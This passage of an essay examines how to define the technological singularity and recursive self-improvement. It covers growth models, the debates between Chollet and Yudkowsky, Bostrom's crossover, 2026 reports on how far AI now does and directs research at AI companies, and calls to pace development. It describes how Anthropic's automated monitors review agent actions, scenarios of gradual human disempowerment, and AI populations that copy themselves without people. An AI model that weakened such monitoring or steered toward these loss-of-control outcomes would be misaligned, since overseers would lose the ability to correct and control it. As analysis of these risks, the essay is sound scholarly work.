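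That figure is reassuring only as an average, because the recent return could be higher. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole gain, the recent return would be about 19 percent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, without equally fast progress, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 percent. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose in a note on the paper, and adds that the evidence doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

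An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose the computing needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is quick until that process needs almost no computing, then stalls. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, and report that many observers think the agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

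This also matters to the civilisation-centred definition, although that definition doesn't require acceleration. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, when organisations share their improvements, the whole research community can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss feedback in the society around it.

### Has civilisation been doing this all along?

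METR notes that some writers on AI apply the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues say that a loose definition could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. The civilisation-centred definition has the same problem. People have been using tools to make better tools for millennia, so perhaps civilisation has always had the capacity for sustained self-directed enhancement, and there was never a turning point.

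François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He was attacking Good's idea, not defending another definition. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A very gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read.
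2. Most of our ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing AI, lies in shared tools such as books, mathematics and computers.
3. Civilisation is therefore a system that already improves itself, and has done so for a long time.
4. Its progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel the effect of feedback. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.
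5. Better brains, including artificial ones, will add to this process without changing its character.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation contains positive feedback but says that feedback loops can differ enormously in speed. A nuclear explosion is also a feedback loop, and familiarity with slower loops doesn't make it safe. He also argues that many of Chollet's points would also imply that humans couldn't be much smarter than chimpanzees, whose intelligence depends on their surroundings too.

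His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days surpassed everything humans had learned about Go over many centuries. This shows that a single system can get much further than a whole civilisation, at least in Go. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world, while AI research involves slow and expensive experiments. Yudkowsky allows for this when he guesses that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster, which would still be an extraordinary change.

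Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about linear progress partly because they are discussing different things. Yudkowsky says that a graph of world GDP refutes Chollet, since output has grown exponentially. But he broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a steady pace, which he blames on how people organise it. Economic output can grow exponentially while science progresses steadily, so both descriptions can be correct. The exponent for civilisation can't be inferred from either without first deciding what capability means.

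The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar position to Chollet's in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. He doubts that an individual mind can make itself more intelligent, and compares the idea to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A compiler can produce a faster version of itself, but the gains soon run out. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does make sense for human civilisation. People born 10,000 years ago could learn as well as we can, but we have inherited tools for thinking, such as a number system that makes long division easy. Each tool helps people invent others, and it takes a large population to invent many of them.

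Chollet and Chiang cite civilisation as evidence that the singularity is not coming. Someone who accepts the civilisation-centred definition could instead conclude from the same facts that the singularity happened long ago.

### Growth modes and the wise singleton

If it did happen long ago, the history of economic growth suggests some possible dates. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides that history into modes, each with a roughly constant rate of growth. When people lived by hunting, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years. After the invention of farming it doubled about every 900 years, and since the industrial revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

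Within each mode, growth is exponential, with $p = 1$. Between modes, $k$ jumps, from about 0.000003 a year for hunters to 0.0008 for farmers and 0.046 for industry. One could also fit a single smooth curve to all of history, with $p$ above 1 for most of it. The records from before about 1800 are probably too poor to determine which description is right.

Hanson also calls the start of farming and the start of industry singularities, because growth changed so abruptly. Under the civilisation-centred definition, faster growth alone does not make either one a singularity, because the definition requires a new capacity. If hunters could already keep improving their tools indefinitely, they had passed the singularity before farming began.

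The *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*, which Bostrom proposes in *Superintelligence*, makes the problem worse. A singleton is a political order so well coordinated that it faces no opposition, and a wise one is patient and careful about existential risks. A set of capabilities is above the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could eventually colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low, and that the technology and intelligence of present-day humanity already exceed it. A wise singleton could take its time, since natural disasters that threaten the whole species are rare, and it could become wiser before it tried anything dangerous.

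If patience can replace technology to this extent, humanity may have passed the threshold long ago. A united and endlessly patient Bronze Age civilisation might eventually have reached the stars if it had survived several thousand years of slow discovery.

But Bostrom's threshold concerns what humanity could do if it were wise and united, and humanity has never been either. On the stricter reading of capacity, a civilisation also needs a working way to decide on enhancement and carry it out, which a collection of rival Bronze Age kingdoms did not have. Humanity may therefore have long had the materials necessary for a singularity without having passed one. This answer works only if the definition includes the requirement about decisions.

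### Three repairs and their costs

Defenders of the civilisation-centred definition could accept that the singularity is in the past. The definition would still be coherent, but it would no longer refer to the future event that most people want to talk about. There are three fairly natural ways to change it to exclude ordinary history.

The definition could set a minimum rate by requiring that a civilisation be able to double its capability within a certain number of years. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel face a similar choice in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, where they ask how big, how long and how fast an explosion would have to be. They accept that "intelligence explosion" could describe earlier phases of history, but they reserve the term for the phase Good described because they consider it qualitatively new.

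Any minimum rate is arbitrary. The modern economy already qualifies if the limit on doubling time is twenty years, but not if it is ten. A minimum rate is also hard to reconcile with the example that introduced the civilisation-centred definition, a society that uses genetics to make each generation cleverer. If each generation were 10 percent more capable than the last, and generations took 25 years, capability would double in about 180 years. A limit long enough to include this society would also include industrial civilisation.

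Oddly, a civilisation could also pass such a singularity and then undo it. If the minimum is 2 percent a year, the civilisation with $p = 0.5$ in the first table meets it for about 33 years and then drops below it, even though its capability never stops growing. Requiring $p$ to exceed 1 would avoid this, but the definition would then require an explosion and would differ from Good's idea only in allowing other means.

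Chiang's example suggests distinguishing the future from the past by whether minds themselves improve. People have acquired better tools for thinking, but their minds have hardly changed in 10,000 years. The definition could therefore require that a civilisation be able to keep improving its members' minds, by genetics, implants or any other means. This requirement excludes writing, numerals and the steam engine. It also fits Vinge's view that superhuman minds were essential.

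This repair makes the definition much less neutral about means. A civilisation that left its members' minds alone but went on improving its institutions and machines for a million years would never qualify, however powerful it became. The line between minds and tools is also blurred, since learning to read physically changes the brain. If Chollet is right that our tools are part of our intelligence, people have been altering their minds since the invention of writing, and the repair excludes nothing. Building a superintelligent machine would also count only if the machine were a member of the civilisation, and people may disagree about whether it is.

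Most past growth came from people solving their own problems, such as farmers who wanted more grain and merchants who wanted quicker arithmetic. Hardly anyone chose that civilisation's capabilities should keep growing, and no one could have carried out such a choice. The definition could therefore require deliberate direction, meaning that a civilisation can choose its enhancement as a whole, rather than only that its members can make separate choices that add up to growth.

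This is probably the best of the repairs, because it relies only on the phrase "self-directed", which is already in the definition. It needs no numbers and applies equally to genetics, machines and institutions. It also explains why Bostrom's threshold doesn't settle the question, since a wise singleton could direct its own growth, while humanity so far can do so only slightly, if at all.

Because direction comes in degrees, the repair may replace a sharp turning point with a long, gradual change. Governments have funded research for centuries, and by the middle of the 20th century some were planning it on a large scale. The repair also makes speed irrelevant. If machines improved themselves a thousandfold in a year while no human or machine was directing the process, that would be an intelligence explosion but not a singularity under the repaired definition.

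## Who directs the enhancement

The requirement of deliberate direction depends heavily on the meaning of "self". In "self-improvement", whoever is being improved does the work of improving. In "self-directed" enhancement, they also choose the improvement. The civilisation-centred definition requires both, so it excludes laser eye surgery, which the patient chooses but does not carry out. It also excludes a machine rewriting its own training code on an engineer's orders, because the machine does not choose the enhancement.

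It's also unclear whether the improved thing is still the same self. AI companies usually train a new model and retire the old one. If one model wrote all the code for a better successor, it would not have improved itself. The question is easier for civilisations, since we can say that Japan industrialised even though nobody who lived there in 1870 is alive today.

Some AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any use of AI to help build better models. Others, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), mean AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told reporters that the first kind has gone on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. The second kind has not happened yet.

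### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the name *crossover* to the point beyond which a system's own actions, rather than work that others do on it, drive most of its further improvement. If $w_s$ is the improvement per year that comes from the system and $w_o$ is the improvement per year that comes from everyone else, the system is past the crossover when

$$\frac{w_s}{w_s + w_o} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

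Bostrom introduced the idea to predict when growth would speed up, but the condition applies to anything that can improve.

A machine passes the crossover when it contributes more to its own design than its engineers do. A company passes it when its own research contributes more to its improvement than the software and ideas it buys from suppliers. A company that only makes bicycles could do this, so a company needn't be fully general in Critch's sense to pass. A civilisation that gets all its improvements from alien visitors hasn't passed it. Humanity's main outside source of improvement was natural selection, so humanity presumably passed the crossover in prehistory, once people were learning from one another faster than their genes were changing.

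Who directs the enhancement depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. As Anthropic hands more of its research to Claude, Claude gets closer to the crossover, but Anthropic as a whole does not, because it includes both Claude and the engineers.

Dividing credit for joint work is harder still. Suppose an engineer spends an hour choosing an experiment and a group of AI agents spends a thousand hours running it. Measured in hours, the agents did 99.9 percent of the work, but the result needed both. By that measure, machines could do nearly all the work of AI research for years while people still made nearly all the important choices.

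Passing the crossover in work isn't enough for self-direction. A forest spreads almost entirely by its own activity, but nobody thinks it has chosen to. The civilisation-centred definition therefore also needs a crossover in who makes the choices.

### How much of AI research machines direct

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in research work. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026.

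| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt | Give the prompt and supervise | 26 percent |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Does large parts of a task | Direct the work closely | More than 64 percent |
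| AL0 to AL2 | Less, or nothing | Most or all of the work | Less than 10 percent |

"Leads" is a misleading word for AL4, because a person still decides what the task is. The machine finds its own problems only at AL5. In the terms used to define the singularity, people still direct the enhancement, although Claude does much of it.

The numbers also call for caution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, it may not be responsible for a quarter of the progress.

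Human supervision may also be more limited than it sounds. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Both systems check for dangerous behaviour, and staff presumably also review the results of their own projects. Still, machines already do most of the monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, so the company has a reason to reduce it.

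OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result. Because the definition includes human direction, the claim, even taken at face value, is about carrying out research tasks rather than choosing them. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

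OpenAI also rates its models for their ability to improve AI. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) stated that none of the models it covered reached the High threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new model's system card as saying that it is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally to reach High, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant roughly that the model was as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, while fully automated research belonged to the next level, Critical. If those meanings still hold, the new rating means that people have much better help, but it is little evidence of who is in charge.

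The evidence for Google is weaker. The personal newsletter *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models building the next models together. It also reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Neither statement includes a definition or a measurement. Brin's description fits the loose sense of RSI, in which people take part.

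The newsletter's figures also allow a rough guess at how close Claude is to the crossover. It reports that METR, after studying Anthropic from the inside, estimated that capabilities there were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. The increase is 0.9 of the old pace, so AI's part is 0.72 of the old pace, or about 38 percent of current progress. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, would put the share between 27 and 51 percent. These numbers are second-hand and leave out any help AI was already giving at the old pace. Based on them, Claude is probably short of the crossover, though perhaps not by much.

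### Growth that nobody chooses

People still choose what the machines work on, but that doesn't mean civilisation as a whole chooses. Engineers pick experiments and executives set budgets, all knowing what competitors will do if they hesitate. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble on arrangements that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". On this view, technological growth is like the price of bread in that it depends on everyone's decisions but nobody chooses the outcome.

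A simple game makes the objection precise. Two laboratories, A and B, can each pace their research or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Laboratory A is better off racing whatever laboratory B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although both would prefer the outcome in which each gets 3. Each laboratory chooses deliberately, but neither wants the resulting overall pace, and adding more laboratories makes the problem worse.

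The usual reply is that people build institutions to escape this kind of trap. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each producer would have profited by continuing to make them. The treaty made staying out less attractive by restricting trade with countries that did not join. One could say that humanity chose this, in the sense that a different decision by its institutions would have led to a different result. This seems a reasonable test of whether a civilisation directs its growth, though it is demanding, because most research and investment would fail it.

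A deeper worry is that a group can't choose, because it has no mind of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine this in *Group Agency* (2011). For example, three states might agree to automate AI research only if it is both safe and worth the cost. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but not worth the cost, and the third thinks it is worth the cost but not safe. Two of the three think it is safe and two think it is worth the cost, but two oppose going ahead. The group's majority opinions are therefore inconsistent, even though each state's own opinions are consistent.

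The states can avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and letting the decision follow, but then they go ahead even though two of the three think they shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that groups can be agents if they have procedures that keep their collective judgements coherent. Their argument is convincing. It implies that a civilisation's choice isn't simply a count of what its members want, and that a civilisation with no such procedures can't choose anything, however reasonable its members are.

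### The calls to pace AI

Several people tried to bring about such a choice in 2026. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as writing in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. According to The Next Web, the company reasoned that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was in the lead. Anthropic therefore wanted a mechanism that would cover laboratories in several countries and let each check on the others.

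Suppose verification lets laboratory B notice quickly if laboratory A begins to race, and B would then start racing too. A's reward for racing while B paces falls from 4 to 2, so pacing becomes A's better choice as long as B is pacing. If B is already racing, A should still race. Verification therefore makes a joint slowdown stable once it has begun, but somebody still has to get everyone to begin.

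In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the industry needs to decide consciously how to manage recursive self-improvement. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that he described two approaches. Developers could keep building more capable systems while strengthening oversight, or they could coordinate a slowdown when they need time to build confidence in safety. He favoured combining the two. According to Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, he wanted a process that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month, and the heads of some rival companies said they agreed.

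This is urgent partly because OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (Fortune, 2026).

So far, companies have mostly restrained themselves individually and briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back one model in September and briefly paused training of its most capable systems. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released a successor in November. This was a real choice, but one made by a company rather than a civilisation, and two months is too short to tell whether a broader choice will follow.

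It is also unclear who should make the choice. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". No existing body could make such a choice for the whole world, but people have started using the bodies that do exist. EconoTimes reports that nonprofits in California have asked a court to bar five groups of developers from building more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems. Such an injunction would be a collective choice, but only by one legal system.

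Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence", according to Outlook India. He assumes that humanity can act collectively. People who call for pacing AI are trying to create that ability, and they could succeed without slowing anything down. If the world's states had a working way to stop AI research, they would be directing their own enhancement even if they decided, after a proper debate, to continue at full speed. They would not be directing it if they wanted to stop and couldn't, even if research happened to go slowly.

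### Capability grows while human influence shrinks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence without a sudden takeover or an AI that wants power. The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to spread it. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when they have no formal power.

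If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work in each of these roles, the dependence disappears. A firm that leaves its decisions to AI outcompetes one that waits for human managers. A state that lives off taxes on automated firms has less reason to care what its citizens think. Rich firms can also lobby governments, and governments can shape culture, so people can't easily use one of these systems to regain control of another. Kulveit and co-authors think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, even if each AI obeyed its designers.

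A good objection, at least for the early stages, is that people would still own the machines and could still vote. If each person had a loyal AI adviser, they might even defend their interests better than they do now. The objection is less persuasive for later stages, because ownership and votes only work while courts and officials enforce them, and by then machines might be doing most of that enforcing. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of them largely ignore their citizens, although Norway shows that this isn't inevitable.

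Suppose the argument is right and output has grown a hundredfold in a generation. AI systems run the firms, the ministries and the newspapers. A large majority of people vote to slow things down, but nothing changes. Has this world passed the singularity?

Under most machine-centred definitions it has, provided that the machines are intelligent enough or improve quickly enough. The failed vote is irrelevant.

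Under the civilisation-centred definition, the answer depends on who belongs to the civilisation. If only humans do, the civilisation has lost capability regardless of output, because humans can no longer bring about even a pause when they choose to. They may once have had the capacity for self-directed enhancement and then lost it.

If the AIs are members too, the civilisation as a whole can do far more than before, but it still might not direct itself. In Kulveit's story, nobody has to want the outcome, because competition favours the firms and states that hand over the most to AIs. The AIs could make millions of sensible local decisions, as farmers and merchants did for centuries, without any way to decide together where the civilisation should go.

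### Whether AIs are members

AI agents that write code for other agents and for people seem to pool their knowledge and pass it on, as members of a civilisation do. Membership presumably also requires doing something with the knowledge, such as testing it or adding to it, since a library stores knowledge and passes it on without being a member. By that standard, a research agent is a better candidate for membership than a library, and in some ways a better one than many people.

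Requiring members to have a say in collective decisions would be too strict, because children have no vote but clearly belong to their society. Membership in this sense is also separate from moral standing, since a dairy cow may have moral claims on a society without contributing any ideas to it.

If AIs count as members of the civilisation that directs the enhancement, any loss of human control can be described as self-government by a larger group. By the same reasoning, a conquered people would still be ruling themselves once their conquerors were counted as members. The conquest example suggests that self-direction also depends on how the new members got in. A country that votes to join a federation has directed its own future, even if the federation later outvotes it, while a country that a neighbour annexes has not. Similarly, a civilisation that chose to share its decisions with AIs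 could count the result as its own, but one that drifted into sharing them because competition left no firm able to hold out could not.

A drawback of this condition is that someone has to judge whether a handover was a real choice. People will disagree about that, especially when the handover consists of thousands of small steps that each seemed reasonable.

### An AI population without humans

In early 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, proposed a milestone that makes the question of membership hard to avoid. The post, also published on the EA Forum, defines a *completely self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

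This is close to Elias's test for living technology but stricter, because a factory that rebuilt itself unchanged for a million years would pass only his. The AIs would first have to stay switched on, which means using robots to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips. To multiply, they might begin by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new data centres. To keep growing until they reached physical limits, they would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran out, which would require discovering new science.

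The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every power station but people had kept those jobs, the AI population might not be self-sufficient if those people died. The post's author considers this an advantage because they expect companies to automate the whole chain quickly once they can. They forecast that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Five years seems very fast, because physical industry usually changes more slowly than software. The author thinks cultural and regulatory obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by only a couple of years.

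Self-sufficiency is a capacity, like the one in the civilisation-centred definition, and the AIs could have it while everyone was still alive. It does not determine who directs the growth. People might own the whole system and be able to stop it whenever they liked, in which case a human civilisation would be directing an unusually capable set of tools. Or people might have lost control long before the AIs became self-sufficient, since, as the post points out, AIs could dominate the world while still relying on humans for some physical work. Kulveit's world, for example, could arrive while the machines would still rust within months without human repair.

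If a plague that the machines had nothing to do with killed every human and the AIs carried on, they would be past Bostrom's crossover, since no one else would be left to work on them. If the AIs had been members of our civilisation, it would have lost most of its original members but survived, as a town survives when its founding families die out. If they hadn't been members, our civilisation would have ended, and another might have begun in its place.

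Either way, the survivors don't necessarily direct themselves. The AIs copy themselves, and some versions will probably do so faster than others. Unless they can agree on limits, the fast copiers will take over, whether or not any of the AIs want this. This growth would again be natural selection, acting on much cleverer organisms. It could go on for centuries and produce enormously intelligent machines, so it would count as a singularity under almost any machine-centred definition. Under the civilisation-centred definition, the machines would face the same problem as the two laboratories, and would need to build their own institutions to solve it.

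## Which beings the event affects

On a machine-centred definition, the bearer is a machine. The directors may be a few thousand engineers and executives, the machine itself, or nobody. Everyone else, more than eight billion people, can only be a bystander. A superintelligence might ruin a farmer by making her crop worthless, or cure her malaria, but she would play no part in the singularity itself.

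At least one definition of this kind could include humans. In the reply to his commentators, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion in terms of "intelligent systems", not machines. A series of ever more intelligent people would fit this wording, and those people would be both bearers and directors.

Under a civilisation-centred definition, the singularity happens to a civilisation, so who takes part depends on who its members are. If members are those who add to a shared stock of knowledge and pass it on, most adults qualify. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal probably don't belong to the civilisation that most of us share, because they drive outsiders away, contribute nothing to the rest of humanity's knowledge and take very little from it. If our civilisation passed the singularity, they would not take part, even though they are human.

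Members of a civilisation also do not necessarily share in its gains. Its capability can grow tenfold while some of them can do no more than before, just as a company's profits can rise while its cleaners' wages stay the same.

### Roles and effects

It is tempting to read off from a definition whom the singularity affects. The following argument suggests that this is a mistake:

1. A definition of the singularity settles what kinds of being can take part, as bearer or director.
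2. Which beings the event affects also depends on what the event causes.
3. A definition leaves at least some of those effects open.
4. So no definition settles by itself which beings the event affects.

If the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, it can happen and change hardly anyone's life. Engineers could build a superintelligence on a computer with no outside connections, watch it for a day, and destroy it along with all their notes. That would be a singularity under this definition, just as it would be if they had instead connected the machine to everything, which might change everyone's life.

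Bearers seem to be an exception, because the event increases their capability and so must change any bearer that already exists. But a change in something needn't be good or bad for it. A machine with no experiences or interests would not benefit from becoming a thousand times more capable, just as a laptop does not benefit from extra memory. The event might not affect directors at all. An engineer could start the decisive training run and die before it finished.

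Some definitions require a singularity to affect humans. Von Neumann's singularity was a point after which human affairs as we know them could not continue, and Thorstad and Wood both require a discontinuity in human history. On these definitions, anyone who knew that a singularity had happened would also know that it had affected humans.

This is correct, and it means that step 4 is true only in a weaker form. A definition can guarantee an effect on any group by using the name "singularity" only for events that affect that group. If that group is people, nobody can tell whether a singularity has happened by examining the machines alone, because the answer depends on what the machines do to people.

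A definition can guarantee that the singularity affects some group, but it will rarely specify every being affected or whether the event is good or bad for them. For example, a definition on which the singularity ends human affairs as we know them would be satisfied if everyone died, if everyone became rich and immortal, or if half of humanity thrived while the other half starved.

### Humans as bystanders

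Vinge expects superhuman minds to surpass humans roughly as much as humans surpass animals, partly because they would think faster. Animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen if they tried something. He thinks minds that could run such simulations much faster still would surpass us by a similar margin. He also uses the comparison to argue against Good's hope for a docile machine, since a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

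Vinge suspects that extinction is not the most frightening possible result. A post-human world would still have plenty of uses for minds with roughly human ability, inside autonomous devices or as minor parts of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but so devoted to a single task that a person who behaved that way today would be put in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

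Vinge hopes that, at best, humans will become their own successors and those who prefer to stay as they are will be treated kindly. They might even be allowed to feel like the masters of godlike slaves. Such treatment depends on the goodwill of the stronger party. I. J. Good reportedly proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge admires the rule but admits it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it.

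The comparison with animals is of limited use, because people treat different animals so differently. They pamper dogs, poison rats, cage hens and protect tigers. Intelligence explains little of this, since people farm pigs, which are probably about as clever as dogs. Humans will also have some influence over what the first superhuman minds are like, which chimpanzees never had over humans. Vinge accepts this when he writes that we have the freedom to set the initial conditions, although he adds that it may not be obvious which way to nudge an avalanche.

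Knowing that the bearer is a machine is also not enough to predict how bystanders will fare. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) complains that popular stories offer either a benevolent AI or a psychopathic one, and that both are human stereotypes. He describes a third possibility, in which a machine without our biological heritage might not share the human habit of thinking of the self as separate from the rest of the world. He counts the fear of one's own extinction among the signs of this habit. Such a machine would have one less reason to see humans as rivals, but it could still want their land and electricity for some other purpose.

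Chalmers distinguishes four possible places for humans in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are:

- *Extinction.* Humans die out.
- *Isolation.* Humans carry on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world.
- *Inferiority.* Humans and machines share a world, and humans are the lesser party.
- *Integration.* Humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by *uploading*, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer.

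Chalmers thinks many people would find isolation unattractive because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority would make our lives seem much less significant, and it might not be workable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do. He prefers integration, though he expects that keeping up with the machines would eventually mean giving up the biological brain altogether.

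All four outcomes could follow the same intelligence explosion, so they show the difference between taking part in an event and being affected by it. Integration is unusual because it turns bystanders into bearers as the explosion continues.

But integration is good for people only if they survive it, which requires an upload to be conscious. Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that it would be. Surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, and the person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or if it faded slowly while the person sincerely insisted that nothing was different, so he concludes that it probably stays throughout. Philosophers who think that consciousness requires living tissue reject this conclusion, and if they are right, integration by uploading would amount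 to extinction. A separate problem is that even a conscious upload might be only a copy of the person.

### Enhanced and unenhanced people

If only some people enhance their intelligence, the others may suffer for it. *Moral Enhancement* describes the usual worry that enhanced people will outcompete everyone else for jobs, or discriminate against them for being less intelligent. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly.

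Some advantages are purely relative. If everyone grew ten centimetres taller, nobody would see better at a concert. Intelligence is only partly relative, because clever people also invent medicines that everyone can take. Suppose everyone earns 100 today, and after enhancement the enhanced earn 1,500 and the unenhanced 150. The unenhanced can buy more food and better phones than before, but they may no longer afford a house in any city where the enhanced want to live. Whether they have gained or lost depends on how much of what they want is in fixed supply.

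Veitas and Weinbaum expect a future of abundance in which survival is no longer something that people have to compete for. This would answer the worry about income fairly well, but some disadvantages have nothing to do with income. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes one of them:

1. We think it permissible to run political systems that are too complicated for children and some cognitively disabled adults, and that in some cases exclude them by law.
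2. Greatly enhanced people could coordinate in ways far more sophisticated than ordinary adults can follow.
3. By the same reasoning, they would be entitled to replace our institutions with theirs, even though we could no longer take part.

The argument is uncomfortable because most of us accept step 1. I think it is weaker than it looks, because most children grow up and join the system that excluded them. The exclusion of disabled adults is permanent, but many people already think it should be reduced, not used as a precedent. The argument still shows how the unenhanced could lose their place in politics without anyone breaking a rule we now endorse.

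Enhanced people might also matter more, morally, than we do. A being's *moral status* is, roughly, how much its interests count and what others may do to it. If enhanced people had a higher status than ordinary people, it might be permissible to sacrifice us for their sake, much as most people now think it permissible to sacrifice mice for ours. *Weak transhumanism* summarises the dispute. Allen Buchanan denies that enhancement could raise anyone's status above that of a person, while J. Gray argues that radical enhancement might lower it. Whether enhancement changes moral status probably depends on the kind of enhancement, since nobody would claim a higher status for an otherwise ordinary person who could run at 100 miles an hour.

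Buchanan's view seems more plausible to me, because we don't usually think that a genius has a stronger right to life than anyone else. He also argues that even if beings of higher status did appear, ordinary people would keep whatever rights they have as persons. That is reassuring about how the enhanced ought to treat ordinary people, but they might not act that way.

*Moral Enhancement* suggests an exception to all these worries. If people used the same technology to improve their own motives, the enhancement would be much less likely to harm others. An elite that made itself kinder before making itself more intelligent would be far less sinister than the one that worried the reviewer.

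The civilisation-centred definition is rather poor at revealing inequality of this sort. Enhanced and unenhanced people would both be part of the civilisation, which is the bearer, even if 1 percent of them received all the new abilities. Vinge's definition describes their situations more accurately, because the only people it treats as bearers are those with superhuman intelligence.

### Animals

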